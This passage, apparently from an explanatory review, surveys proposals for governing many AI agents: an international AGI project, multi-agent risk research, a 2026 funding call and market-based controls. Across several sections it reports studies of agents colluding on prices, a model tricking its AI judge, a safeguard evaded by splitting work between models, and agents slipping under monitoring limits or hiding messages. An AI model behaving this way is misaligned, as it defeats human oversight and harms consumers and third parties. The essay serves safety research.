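Under MacAskill's plan, the United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough to win ordinary decisions alone, but major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or whether to amend the treaty, would need two-thirds. The other eight founders would share 15 per cent, so if all nine agreed they would just reach that threshold, with 67 per cent. The reasoning in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is that giving other countries influence over a few important decisions may bring most of the benefits of an international project, while leaving the United States to run it from day to day.

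Votes are of little use if the project can ignore them. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a centralised project from ignoring them once it had enormous power. They think competition is a more robust restraint, because a company has to keep up with its rivals to survive, whereas a project's rules are a policy it can reverse.

Some of MacAskill's limits depend less on whether the project obeys them. Half of its computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have switches that could shut down its data centres. The project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founding country only a part. He suspects that the United States might refuse this arrangement, and suggests a milder version in which each founding country owns some of the chips and can destroy its own. Either version would make a takeover harder, but a unilateral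 switch would also let one nervous government stop a project that was working well.

Internal safeguards could help too. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a team that estimates the risk of catastrophe at every stage of development and is separate from the people who manage that risk. It also recommends response plans for several emergencies, including power grabs from within the project.

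These limits are strongest before the project has superintelligence, which it might use to persuade or disarm the governments that hold the switches. A singleton, by Bostrom's definition, can defeat any threat to its supremacy, so no outside body could enforce its constitution. Restraint would have to come from dividing power within it, as in a democratic republic. But republics rely on large numbers of people who can refuse unlawful orders, and AI could make those people unnecessary. The AI systems would then have to refuse such orders themselves. MacAskill's draft treaty allows for this by letting a two-thirds majority set limits on what the project's AI is aligned to, so that it isn't loyal to any one country or person. This only works if the project can align its AI reliably and outsiders can check for secret loyalties, so a world-level authority depends on alignment at least as much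 as the approach that puts alignment first does.

The treaty would also be temporary, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. That would give people time to correct the design, if the project is still willing to renegotiate. MacAskill has since become more hesitant about the idea. He now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up its own progress only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. If so, a monopoly that could pause development would be less useful, which weakens the case for accepting its dangers.

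A regulator is easier to limit because it doesn't need supreme power. Courts can overrule it, legislatures can replace it, and the companies it regulates can criticise it in public. It could enforce the one-table rule without building the assistants or deciding where people eat, but it would need enough information about the agents and jurisdiction over their owners.

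## The case for studying the whole population of agents and owners

A regulator could test every agent in a market individually and still miss a danger that appears only when the agents interact. Hammond and colleagues recount how, in 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept reacting to each other until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose one program always sets its price 1 per cent below its rival's, and the other always sets its price 30 per cent above, because its seller has better reviews. Each time both have adjusted, the price is 0.99 × 1.30 = 1.287 times what it was before, so a $50 book passes $24 million after 52 rounds. If the second program set its price only 1 per cent above, the multiplier would be 0.99 × 1.01 = 0.9999, and the price would slowly fall. Whether the price rises or falls depends on both rules, so neither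 seller could predict it by studying only their own.

People who would start with the whole population of agents and owners mainly argue that outcomes depend on how agents interact, so facts about each agent alone don't settle whether the population is safe. A safety property *composes* if a group has it whenever every member has it. Setting a sensible price, given what a rival charges, doesn't compose, and people who favor this approach think many safety problems are similar.

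Group behaviour can sometimes be predicted from the individual agents. Anyone who knew both pricing rules, and knew that each program was tracking the other's price, could have predicted the $24 million textbook. But owners rarely know how other people's agents work, and an agent built on a language model has no one-line rule to look up. Better individual agents can also prevent some group failures. If either program had capped its textbook prices at $500, the spiral would have stopped. The rush for restaurant tables is harder to fix, because an assistant that holds back on its own only makes things worse for its user.

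### How the idea developed

Safety researchers already knew that a single AI system usually pursues a measurable stand-in for what its designers want, and that if it optimizes the stand-in hard enough, the result is no longer what they want. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that several agents can cause this failure together when none of them could do it alone. Suppose ten delivery firms each have a routing agent, and a back street is quicker than the main road as long as fewer than 50 vans an hour use it. Each agent learns that sending its own firm's eight vans an hour that way saves time. When all ten do so, 80 vans an hour jam the street.

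Manheim calls this *accidental steering*. He also lists coordination failures and three kinds of exploitation, in which one agent takes advantage of what another is predictably trying to optimise, feeds it false or selected information, or interferes with its goals directly. He thinks some such failures are unavoidable, because an agent can only use a simplified model of the others and the possibilities multiply with each added agent. Even without betting, two players of Texas Hold'em face about 2.8 trillion possible situations, and a third player raises that to about 3,300 trillion. With betting, each player also has to work out what the others' bets reveal and which are bluffs.

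Manheim's definition of a multi-agent failure is narrower than the field's current concerns. It covers cases where an agent's behaviour damages its own results because of what other agents do. If two restaurants' pricing agents kept dinner expensive, that wouldn't count, because both would benefit. Manheim accepted that a single dominant AI system is a more important source of existential risk, but he wanted more attention to groups of agents because their failures were already happening, largely unnoticed.

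Critch and Krueger also think it's wise to work out technical solutions before the world becomes unstable enough to need them. An optimist might expect people who can each delegate safely to their own AI systems to sort out the rest through treaties and standards. One precedent is the Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in 1987 to ban the gases that damage the ozone layer, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. A pessimist might think instead of the First World War, when armies had machine guns and mustard gas but their commanders had not adapted their tactics to them. Critch and Krueger don't say which comparison is better, and their argument for preparing early doesn't depend on expecting the worst. It is a good argument if agents may act faster than governments can negotiate, since the ozone treaty's success depended on having years to reach it.

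*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda that Jesse Clifton wrote for the Center on Long-Term Risk in the same year, focuses on preventing conflict between very powerful AI systems. It draws on research into why parties sometimes fight when both would be better off with a deal. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them. The first would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 20 by fighting. War is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 to the first country and 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20 to the second. A lottery for the territory with the same odds would be worth 60 and 40. Both should prefer the lottery, but they have to agree on the odds, which each has a reason to misstate, and the loser has to hand over the territory instead of attacking anyway. AI systems might be better than people at making promises that others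 can rely on, but they might also be better at making threats.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed cooperative AI as a field of research distinct from alignment. It describes alignment as a "vertical" problem, because one party is clearly in charge, and cooperative AI as mainly "horizontal", because several principals' preferences count. Researchers in cooperative AI take each party's preferences as given and look for ways to make all the parties better off. These include understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments they can believe, and building institutions, from informal norms to legal systems.

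Dafoe and colleagues thought AI researchers had paid too much attention to games of pure conflict, an unusual kind in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If two players each choose between two actions and rank the four possible outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and in the overwhelming majority the players have some interests in common. Yet many of AI's best-known successes were in games of pure conflict, such as chess and Go. By a rough keyword count, these games received 10 to 15 per cent of the citations that machine-learning papers made to multi-agent work, compared with 2 per cent in economics. Counting types of game doesn't show how often each occurs in real life, though in most dealings between two people's assistants, some bargain could probably help both.

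### Three ways for a group to fail

Dafoe and colleagues warned that skill at cooperating can also help agents to exclude or coerce others. Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation in February 2025, distinguished three failure modes: collusion, miscoordination and conflict. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want. When people do want agents to cooperate, agents with nearly the same goal can miscoordinate, and agents whose goals only partly overlap can come into conflict. Agents with completely opposed goals have no reason to cooperate, because one can gain only if the other loses as much.

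Two agents have the same goal only if they seek the same outcome. Dana's and Omar's assistants both seek the best table in town, but for different people, so their goals conflict. Two assistants working only for Dana would not have this conflict, but they could still miscoordinate, for instance by booking her two dinners on the same night.

Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination with a driving experiment. They gave one copy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 extra training on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another copy extra training on Indian rules, under which drivers pull over to the left. A third model, GPT-4 Vision, described to both drivers simulated scenes of an emergency vehicle approaching from behind on a two-lane road, and each driver chose a move. A run failed if the moves clashed and blocked the vehicle's path. The American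 and Indian drivers failed in 31 of 40 runs (77.5 per cent), while models without the extra training failed in 2 of 40 (5 per cent).

Both drivers were trying to let the vehicle through, and testing either one against its own country's rules could have missed the problem. But the experimenters built the clash into the training, so the 77.5 per cent is weak evidence of how often real agents would clash. A pair of drivers trained on the same country's rules would have been a better comparison, because the extra training may have made the models worse drivers in other ways. An obvious remedy is to train every car on the rules of the country it drives in. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another, except where agents have to decide in a split second or can't spare the resources to communicate.

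Conflict and collusion may not fade in the same way. Hammond and colleagues point out that the agents' own aims conflict with the outcome people want, so more capable agents could make matters worse. Their main example of conflict is GovSim, a set of simulations by Piatti and colleagues in which language-model agents fish from one lake, graze one pasture or share a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing only 54 per cent of the time. In such settings, when one agent takes too much, the others often take more in response.

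As an example of collusion, Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. Adaptive pricing software became common there from 2017, and stations' margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors and by 9 per cent in all markets with some competition. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the programs learned to keep prices up. Pricing software can learn this without anyone intending it, because it is profitable. The programs served their owners well at drivers' expense, so aligning each program more closely with its owner would not have helped the drivers.

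### Seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues identify seven factors that can lead to these failures, largely regardless of the agents' precise goals. They say that the factors overlap and that there may be others.

*Information asymmetries* exist when one agent knows something that another needs to know. An agent selling a sound used car can't easily prove it, because an agent selling a bad one would say the same. Agents may also hide the lowest price they would accept, so a deal that would suit both sides falls through. Some deliberately mislead others. Shearer and colleagues trained an agent to maximise its trading profits, and it learned to manipulate a financial benchmark that other traders relied on. Smarter agents won't necessarily solve this problem, because their incentives often stop them from sharing information.

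*Network effects* depend on how agents are connected. Hammond and colleagues tested how well facts survive as a story passes from one AI editor to the next. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with humour, and tried to answer the original questions from each new version. It got about 96 per cent right at first and under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite.

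If the loss was steady, each rewrite lost about 6 per cent of the answers that were still right. An editor checking a single rewrite might well accept that, particularly in a humorous version, but after eight rewrites more than a third of the original correct answers were gone. The test doesn't separate facts the model left out from facts it got wrong, and omissions are much less worrying. A more careful model would presumably lose less at each step, and an editor who went back to the original article could avoid most of the loss. Still, the experiment is good evidence that individually tolerable errors can add up along a chain. Agents built on the same model bring another network risk, because they may all make the same mistake at once.

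Over time, *selection pressures* affect which kinds of agent spread. Developers train agents towards some behaviour, users keep the ones that serve them well, and other people copy whatever works. If agents succeed by beating others, selection can favour aggression or deceit. Vallinder and Hughes had groups of agents play a repeated game in which they do better by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat, and let later generations inherit the strategies that had done well. Groups of Claude agents cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time throughout. GPT-4 groups started at around 70 per cent and declined, and Gemini groups often stayed below 60 per cent. These are 2024 models, so the ranking may not hold for their successors, but the results suggest that models of similar ability can produce very different societies.

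*Destabilising dynamics* occur when agents keep adapting to one another, as the Amazon pricing programs did. The best-known case is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. According to Hammond and colleagues, later studies concluded that high-speed trading algorithms contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary market imbalances, but did not cause it. Speed makes these dynamics particularly dangerous because people may have no time to step in.

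Problems of *commitment and trust* arise whether or not agents can bind themselves. Without believable promises, two agents may miss a deal that would help both of their owners. But an agent that can bind itself to keep a promise can also bind itself to carry out a threat, and a mistake could force it to do so. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to deter an attack by guaranteeing a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. The threat was convincing partly because people would have had little chance to stop the launch, but that also made a false alarm very dangerous.

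*Emergent agency* is the most speculative factor. A group of agents may have abilities or apparent goals that none of its members has, much as a termite colony builds a mound that no single termite could build or plan. One AI system that plans research, another that predicts the properties of molecules and a third that synthesises chemicals might together be able to design a dangerous compound. The extreme case would be *patchwork AGI*, general capability that arises from a network of narrower agents. Hammond and colleagues have no case study for this factor because they knew of no group of advanced agents whose collective agency posed an obvious risk.

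*Multi-agent security* is about attacks that use several agents or spread between them. Jones and colleagues showed that someone could get harmful work done by dividing it between a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that doesn't. When they tried to produce code with security holes, Claude 3 Opus and a version of Llama 2 with its safeguards broken each succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time alone, but 43 per cent of the time together. The capable model did the difficult but innocent-looking parts, so testing how it responds to openly harmful requests would not reveal the danger.

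An agent may also attack the AI system that is supposed to check its work. Hammond and colleagues trained a small version of Llama 2 on 120 invented documents that mentioned phrases that can trick language models. They then asked it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible on a scale from 0 to 10, without telling it to use the phrases. When it was told that another language model would do the scoring, it included one of the phrases about 4 per cent of the time and received a score of 1,000. It never tried this when it expected a human judge.

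### Would better agents be enough?

A change in training stopped Claude from forming cartels in Vending Bench Arena, and better training might also fix some of these failures. A better editor would keep more of the facts, and a better-trained reviewer wouldn't try to trick its judge. Training would help less with the petrol stations, where the software did what its owners would have wanted, or with shared lakes and pastures, where one agent's restraint can leave more for the others.

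Hammond and colleagues claim that even capable, aligned agents with very similar goals can produce disastrous outcomes. This claim is about what is possible, and it needs a formal argument to support it. They also concede that agents can do less to help when the people they serve are badly at odds with one another. Agents can more plausibly prevent the many conflicts that well-meaning people are drawn into without wanting them.

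Some of these problems can arise under a single owner, although a supporter of centralised control might attribute them to divided ownership. Hammond and colleagues think miscoordination is most likely when one principal deploys several agents on a shared task, and a company's internal chain of AI editors could lose facts as easily as a chain that runs through several companies. Putting all agents under one authority would remove some conflicts and make the rest easier to study, but it would not remove the need to study them.

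The evidence for the agenda's focus on many owners has a bigger weakness. In each of the news-rewriting and divided-task experiments, one person or team controlled every model. These experiments show that testing agents separately can miss dangers, but they provide no evidence about bargaining or distrust between owners. The clearest real cases with several owners (the petrol stations, the Amazon textbook and the flash crash) involved much simpler software than today's agents. Hammond and colleagues said in 2025 that most of the risks they described had not yet emerged.

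Better evidence is hard to get, partly for commercial reasons. Two companies whose agents will interact in the same market would learn most by testing them together, but each may be unwilling to show the other its unreleased system. If one company paid for such research, its rivals would benefit too.

### The 2026 funding call

On 11 June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a fund of up to $10 million for this work, open to researchers worldwide. Google DeepMind's partners were Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that manages the call; the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity; and the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Google's charitable arm, Google.org, also supported the fund. Google DeepMind said it had spent the past decade making individual models more capable, helpful and safe. Its 2025 safety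 plan had left structural risks out of scope. With this fund, at least one major developer now supports research on both individual models and multi-agent safety.

Applicants could ask for up to $300,000 for exploratory projects or between $300,000 and $1 million for more ambitious ones, with projects lasting one or two years. The fund would cover ten grants of $1 million or 33 of $300,000. Universities and non-profit organisations could apply, but companies could take part only as partners. Applications closed in early August, and the organisers planned to announce decisions in autumn 2026.

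Schmidt Sciences says that three papers inspired the call. One is Hammond and colleagues' report. Google DeepMind's "Distributional AGI Safety" is about general capability that emerges from networks of agents, and ARIA's "Scaling Trust" is about ways for agents to make secure contracts without intermediaries. The call divides the research into four clusters.

| Cluster | Purpose | A sample question |
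|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes and testbeds | Build realistic environments where researchers can study groups of agents safely and repeat one another's experiments | Can small, cheap models stand in for the most advanced agents in a large simulation? |
| The science of agent networks | Learn how the properties of agents and their connections produce the behaviour of the group | How do a group's abilities and its volatility change as it grows or becomes more varied? |
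| Agent infrastructure | Test and strengthen the shared systems that agents use to identify themselves, communicate and make commitments | How can someone revoke an agent's identity if its owner can copy, modify or merge it? |
| Oversight and control | Detect, trace and stop harmful behaviour in groups of agents already in use | Can an observer who sees only some of the messages tell that agents are colluding? |

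The funders particularly want testbeds, because results in the other clusters are hard to compare without them. In the driving experiment, each model made one choice from a short description of a scene, whereas the call is for agents that interact over long periods with tools, memory, money and ways to communicate. The funders also ask researchers to explain when a result from a simulation should be trusted outside it, which is the main doubt about most of the experiments so far.

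The funders favour infrastructure work that improves the protocols companies already use over work that designs replacements. Companies have good reasons to build systems that let agents trade with one another, because this makes the agents more useful. They have less reason to pay for records that would help trace an accident involving someone else's agent. The funders therefore ask applicants to identify a market or coordination failure that makes commercial interests unlikely to solve the proposed problem.

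### What the call leaves out

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* defines the agenda's scope more precisely than the call itself. It excludes work on the alignment, interpretability or robustness of individual agents, as well as defence against prompt injection from malicious websites. It also excludes training agents to be more cooperative if researchers test them only alone or in pairs. This last exclusion follows from the central claim, since an agent that cooperates well with one partner may do badly, or do harm, among many agents.

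The call also excludes studies of toy systems, such as repeated prisoner's dilemmas or simple auctions, unless researchers have a credible way to extend the results to agents that use language, tools and lasting memory in realistic settings. By this standard, the game between Dana's and Omar's assistants would be a starting point at best. Much of the field's theory comes from such games, and the funders evidently think it is now more important to find out which parts of that theory hold for real agents.

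The call excludes solutions that need a single overseer because they don't apply where agents have many owners. This exclusion limits the subject and isn't an argument that centralised control would be dangerous. If a government took control of every advanced AI system, these solutions would apply again.

Power concentration is a more surprising omission. The Cooperative AI Foundation says that technical work targeting disparities in who can deploy capable agents belongs to a separate agenda. Yet the fear of concentrated power is one of the main reasons for preferring many owners to one. Research that met all the call's aims might not address this problem. A market could have honest agents, stable prices and no collusion while a few rich owners, with better agents than everyone else's, won most of the bargains.

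These exclusions don't rule out oversight, which is the subject of one of the four clusters. Schmidt Sciences invites work on circuit breakers, limits on how fast agents may act, and ways to control groups of agents that try to subvert their overseers. The methods have to work when an overseer sees only part of what happens and when owners don't trust one another. A stock exchange, for example, can suspend trading in a crash without owning any of the trading programs or telling them what to buy. This differs from centralised control because the overseer doesn't command the agents, but the difference becomes small if every agent has to use the same exchange or booking website.

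## The case for governing agents through the markets they trade in

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes markets that would govern AI agents much as a stock exchange governs trading programs, through fees, entry requirements and trading halts. Agents with different owners would deal with one another under rules that made harmful behaviour unprofitable, easy to trace or impossible. The Google DeepMind researchers particularly worry that a network of limited agents could become generally intelligent without anyone planning it, but they think such markets would be useful even if that never happened.

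### Patchwork AGI

Most alignment methods suit a world in which one developer builds AGI as a single system and tests it before release. According to the *patchwork AGI hypothesis*, general intelligence may instead arise first in a network of agents that each lack it. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a group of agents producing a financial report. Agent A divides up the work. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, Agent C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, and Agent D writes code to analyse the trends. Agent A then combines the results. If no single agent could have produced the report, the group has an ability that no member has.

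The reasons to expect this are mainly economic. The most powerful model costs more than most tasks justify, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. This creates demand for specialised agents, and for software that sends each task to the right one. If a general model charges $1 for the report and the four specialists charge 15 cents each, hiring the specialists is cheaper as long as finding them and combining their work costs less than 40 cents. Shared standards, such as Google's Agent2Agent protocol, reduce this cost. If it fell almost to zero, Tomašev and colleagues think the network could grow faster than the safety measures for it.

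The change could also be sudden. Someone might release a better orchestrator (an agent like A that divides up work), and agents that had been around for months would become much more capable together. A network that set its own objectives and hired people for narrow jobs would also count as a patchwork, in a weaker sense.

A patchwork AGI might not arrive at a clear moment, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest several signs to watch for. The main one is a network that routinely solves problems none of its members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. Overseers could also track how often new collaborations produce new abilities, and look for stable groups of agents that exchange a lot of information and might be forming an "intelligence core". These are sensible signs to track, but only someone who can see most of the network can do so.

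Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, had already described general intelligence without a general agent. He observed that people use AI for particular tasks, such as translation, and that developing a new AI system is also a set of tasks that AI could increasingly automate. A collection of services that could develop any further service people wanted would be as useful as a single general agent. He called this *Comprehensive AI Services*, and explained in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019) that "comprehensive" corresponds to "general" in AGI.

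Drexler was fairly hopeful about this prospect. He expected that people would guide the development of each service, that most services would have limited tasks, and that there would be little reason to build a general agent that rewrote itself. But he also wanted research into whether competition among services could produce strategic behaviour that nobody had designed. Tomašev and colleagues take this danger more seriously. They think a collection of agents could come to act as a single agent with its own aims, much as a company can pursue aims that none of its employees has.

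### Four layers of defence

Three months earlier, *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) had classified economies of AI agents by whether people design them intentionally or they emerge as people adopt agents. It also classified them by how *permeable* they are, meaning how much events inside them can affect the human economy and vice versa. Tomašev and colleagues expect a highly permeable economy that nobody designed, unless people intervene. The later paper sets out, in four layers, what people could do.

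**Market design** covers the rules for how agents deal with one another. It is the main layer and the most original part of the plan.

**Baseline agent safety** sets a minimum standard that each agent must meet before it may trade. The agent must be aligned, resist attempts to trick it, and stop when an authorised overseer tells it to.

**Monitoring and oversight** is for dangers that the rules fail to prevent. Automated systems would watch the whole market, and several independent groups of human overseers would have the power to investigate and step in. Testers would keep attacking the market to find its weaknesses.

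Regulation would come from outside the market and include standards, insurance, limits on how much power one group of agents can acquire, and international agreements. Courts might hold a group of agents responsible as a single entity, as they do with companies, because it may be impossible to trace a harm to one member.

Several layers are much safer than one if they fail independently. But if the monitors used the same model as the agents, the same trick might fool both. Tomašev and colleagues say their approach depends on the layers' failures being largely uncorrelated.

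### The rules of the market

*Insulation* separates the market from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure, to stop a crash or a dangerous new capability from spreading. Agents would get outside data only through approved gateways, and a person would check their payments, messages and code before these had any effect outside the market. Agents might also have their own currency, so that overseers could contain a crash at the point where agents exchange that currency for ordinary money.

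*Charges for harm* make agents pay for the harm they cause others. In the prisoner's dilemma over restaurant tables, Omar loses 3 points if Dana's assistant grabs while his waits. Suppose the booking website charges 3 points for grabbing. If Omar's assistant waits, Dana now gets 5 − 3 = 2 points if her assistant grabs and 3 if it waits. If Omar's assistant grabs, she gets 1 − 3 = −2 if hers grabs and 0 if it waits. Waiting is now the best response either way, although nobody has told either assistant what to do. To set the charge, the website's operator needs to know roughly how much harm grabbing causes. A small tax on every message or transaction could similarly discourage agents from flooding one another with offers.

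*Identity* rules prevent owners from disowning their agents. Each agent would have an unforgeable identifier in a central directory, linked to its owner's verified legal identity, and a tamper-proof record of its actions. These rules matter because bad reviews don't deter a seller who can get a new name for free. *Agent Bazaar* (2026), a study of simulated marketplaces, examines a single language-model agent that poses as many sellers, with listings that look different but are equally fraudulent.

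*Reputation and deposits* give agents something to lose. An agent would have to put down a deposit before taking on a high-risk job, and would forfeit it if an independent AI overseer found that the agent had behaved maliciously or negligently. Suppose an agent can gain $50 by cheating, has a one-in-five chance of being caught, and keeps the $50 either way. Cheating would then lose the agent money on average if the deposit were more than $250.

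*Smart contracts*, programs that carry out an agreement automatically, would release payment only if the work met the agreed terms. Simple programs can't tell whether a financial report is good, so an AI judge would have to decide. But the agents may try to manipulate the judge, and Tomašev and colleagues want independent bodies to supply and test it.

*Circuit breakers* slow or stop trading when activity becomes dangerously fast or volatile, to prevent chain reactions. The response could range from higher fees for one agent to a pause in all non-essential activity. Other limits are meant to stop a group of agents from rapidly making itself more intelligent. For example, an agent that writes code might be able to contact one that holds data only through a slow, monitored gateway, and a sudden jump in a group's test scores could trigger a cap on its computing power.

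These devices do little about unequal bargaining power. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user the same amount of agent currency to bid for shared resources, an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. They admit that a better agent might still bid more cleverly, and that people without agents would need other protection.

Tomašev and colleagues think a market of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can watch transactions but can't easily read a model's reasoning. This advantage depends on overseers being able to see most of the important activity, so it is much smaller if agents can hide messages in ordinary-looking offers.

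### Testing the rules in simulations

The best evidence for outside enforcement comes from *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). In its experiment, two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly chose how much of several goods to produce. Such firms can raise prices by dividing the goods between them instead of competing. With no rules against this, severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of 90 runs. A written ban in the agents' instructions produced no reliable improvement. Severe collusion fell to 5.6 per cent when separate software checked the market's results for signs of collusion and imposed penalties under a published set of rules.

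This suggests that enforcement can change the behaviour of agents that ignore instructions. But the market had only two firms, and their enforcer could see all the results and had no interests of its own.

*Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) reports much worse results from charges. When simulated agents had to pay the full expected cost of the harm they caused, their total payoff fell from 262 to about −68, while the average chance that a deal was harmful stayed at 31.5 per cent. The payoff fell almost linearly as the charge rose, as one would expect if the agents paid without changing their behaviour. Most of them followed fixed scripts, so they couldn't change it. In a related simulation with the full charge, an adjustable standard for accepting deals cut harm by 34 per cent and raised welfare by 137 per cent compared with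 a fixed one. The first experiment is therefore weak evidence against charging agents that can adapt, but good evidence that charges don't reduce harm when agents can't.

Aiersilan and Savitt's results on circuit breakers are more useful. Their breaker froze any agent whose recent deals looked too harmful. A harm limit of 0.35 worked best for safety. A stricter limit of 0.20 cut the agents' total payoff by about two-thirds and made the remaining deals slightly more harmful on average. In another simulation, some agents did harm without triggering a freeze by staying just below the limit. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to do this and recommend keeping the exact triggers secret.

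A circuit breaker designed for one kind of trader may also miss a crash caused by another. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) measured how three language models traded a stock, then simulated a market of agents that made similar decisions. A single fake headline crashed the market in every run with 400 agents, because each agent sold everything in one order and the orders arrived almost together. The circuit breaker that US exchanges use for large stocks didn't pause trading in any of the 300 runs with a fake headline. Automatic halts and strict loss limits in the software around each model prevented these crashes. This supports having controls on individual agents as well as at the exchange.

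### Agreements without an operator

The British research agency ARIA wants agents to deal with one another safely without a market operator. Its *Scaling Trust* (2026) describes a future in which each person's agent holds that person's private information and makes agreements directly with other agents. Today, two agents would probably have to use a shared platform that sets the rules and fees and can see everything they do. ARIA fears that more and more of people's lives will pass through a few of these platforms. It thinks secure direct agreements would preserve pluralism, because many agents could work together without all depending on one company.

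Its plan relies on two kinds of technology. Modern cryptography can let someone calculate with encrypted data, or prove that they did a calculation correctly. Secure hardware can do similar things and is more practical today, but its guarantees are weaker. An agent would first work out what its user wants to keep private, then negotiate shared terms with the other agent, choose a method that enforces them, and report back with proof of what happened. For example, someone could show a lender their financial history and get proof that the lender had deleted it after making a decision. (ARIA also hopes that agents could negotiate payments for small harms, such as a van's fumes, an idea known as Coasean bargaining.)

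ARIA's *Scaling Trust* programme has nearly £50 million and plans to build an "Arena" in the UK where agents will run small organisations, operate machines and sell real products. In *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Marro describes an early ARIA-funded project on whether agents that don't trust each other can design, negotiate and follow their own contracts.

ARIA and Tomašev and colleagues want verifiable identities and enforceable contracts, but they differ about who should be able to see and stop a deal. In the market Tomašev and colleagues design, an operator keeps a central directory, records every action and can freeze an agent. ARIA would instead rely as much as possible on the two agents' own security methods. ARIA also believes it can make progress on coordination even with "misaligned" agents, whereas Tomašev and colleagues would exclude any that could be detected.

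Technology that keeps agents' dealings private from a platform also keeps them private from an overseer. Two restaurants' pricing agents could use it to make a secret agreement to keep dinner prices high, which neither could break. An operator with access to the agents' records might notice, but the diners would not be party to the agreement and could not inspect it. ARIA acknowledges that teaching agents cryptography could help them collude against humans. Third parties need some other protection, because secure agreements only protect the parties from each other.

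### Better general models

Some of the evidence for patchwork AGI is already out of date. Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models couldn't complete software tasks that would take a person more than about three hours. The best models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A single agent with a search engine and coding tools can also write the financial report that Tomašev and colleagues divided among four agents.

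They anticipate part of this objection, and reply that specialised models might still be slightly cheaper even if general ones became much cheaper. But the saving may be too small to justify using them. If all the prices in the earlier example fell tenfold, the general model would charge 10 cents and the specialists 6 cents in total. The 4 cents saved would have to cover the cost of finding four unfamiliar agents and checking their work.

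Large teams of agents can do more than one agent alone, which is part of the hypothesis. But Schmidt Sciences says most current teams have a single principal, and a team may consist of copies of one general model. Tomašev and colleagues are less worried about a developer that deliberately assembles AGI from parts, because the developer can add safeguards along the way. Evidence for their main concern would have to show agents with different owners becoming generally capable together without a plan.

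A better reason to expect agents to keep depending on one another is that they differ in what they are allowed to do, as well as in what they can do. However intelligent Dana's assistant becomes, it can't lawfully open a hospital's records or approve a loan for a bank, so it will have to deal with agents that can. This makes a large economy of agents likely, though it doesn't mean that AGI will first appear there. Tomašev and colleagues say that their market rules would also help manage dealings between several AGIs, so the case for the rules can hold even if the hypothesis is wrong.

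### Keeping the market insulated

Insulation is the weakest part of the proposal. Agents are valuable because they can affect the outside world, but any channel that lets them do so can also let harm escape. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "leakage problem", and their earlier paper *Virtual Agent Economies* said that a completely sealed market would be useless. They also concede that human checks may fail if agents make more requests than people can review, or if agents learn to manipulate the reviewers.

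Commercial pressure makes this harder. If one market holds every payment until a person has checked it and another releases payments at once, many owners will prefer the faster market. Both operators might like to be careful, but either would lose business by being careful alone. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that no single party controls how permeable the agent economy is. Many agents are already outside any such barrier. Wang and Saxena report that the brokerage Robinhood had more than 150,000 accounts for trading by AI agents by September 2026.

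Tomašev and colleagues suggest starting with small trials, such as a market that manages a university campus's energy use. Safety certificates might let careful agents charge more, and governments might ban dealings with unregistered agents. Trials would help researchers learn which rules work, but wouldn't remove the pressure to relax them. Certificates would help only if buyers cared enough about safety to pay for it, and much of the benefit would go to people other than the buyers. A ban is the most promising of the three because it would apply to all operators, careful or not, but it would need a regulator with authority over all the competing markets. Even with such a regulator, strict checks on the most dangerous actions would probably be more realistic than insulating the whole economy.

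### Who runs the market

A market operator would have a lot of power, because it could decide which agents may enter, set their fees, read their records and freeze their deposits. If everyone needed agents to work or shop, exclusion from the market could be a severe punishment.

Tomašev and colleagues accept that their plan needs some central enforcement, and that powerful people or a patchwork AGI might capture it and use it as a weapon. They are right that solving this will take robust technical and social safeguards, but those safeguards still have to be invented. Other parts of their plan would at least divide the power. For example, several independent bodies would oversee the market, and licensed auditors and insurers would compete to check agents' safety.

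Their advice to keep the monitoring rules secret makes the problem worse. Secrecy stops agents from staying just below a limit, but it also keeps an owner from finding out whether the operator froze her agent fairly. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues made their rules public and still greatly reduced collusion, although more capable agents might have evaded them. As a compromise, the operator could publish the rules and penalties, keep the timing of inspections and the exact triggers secret, and let an outside auditor see everything.

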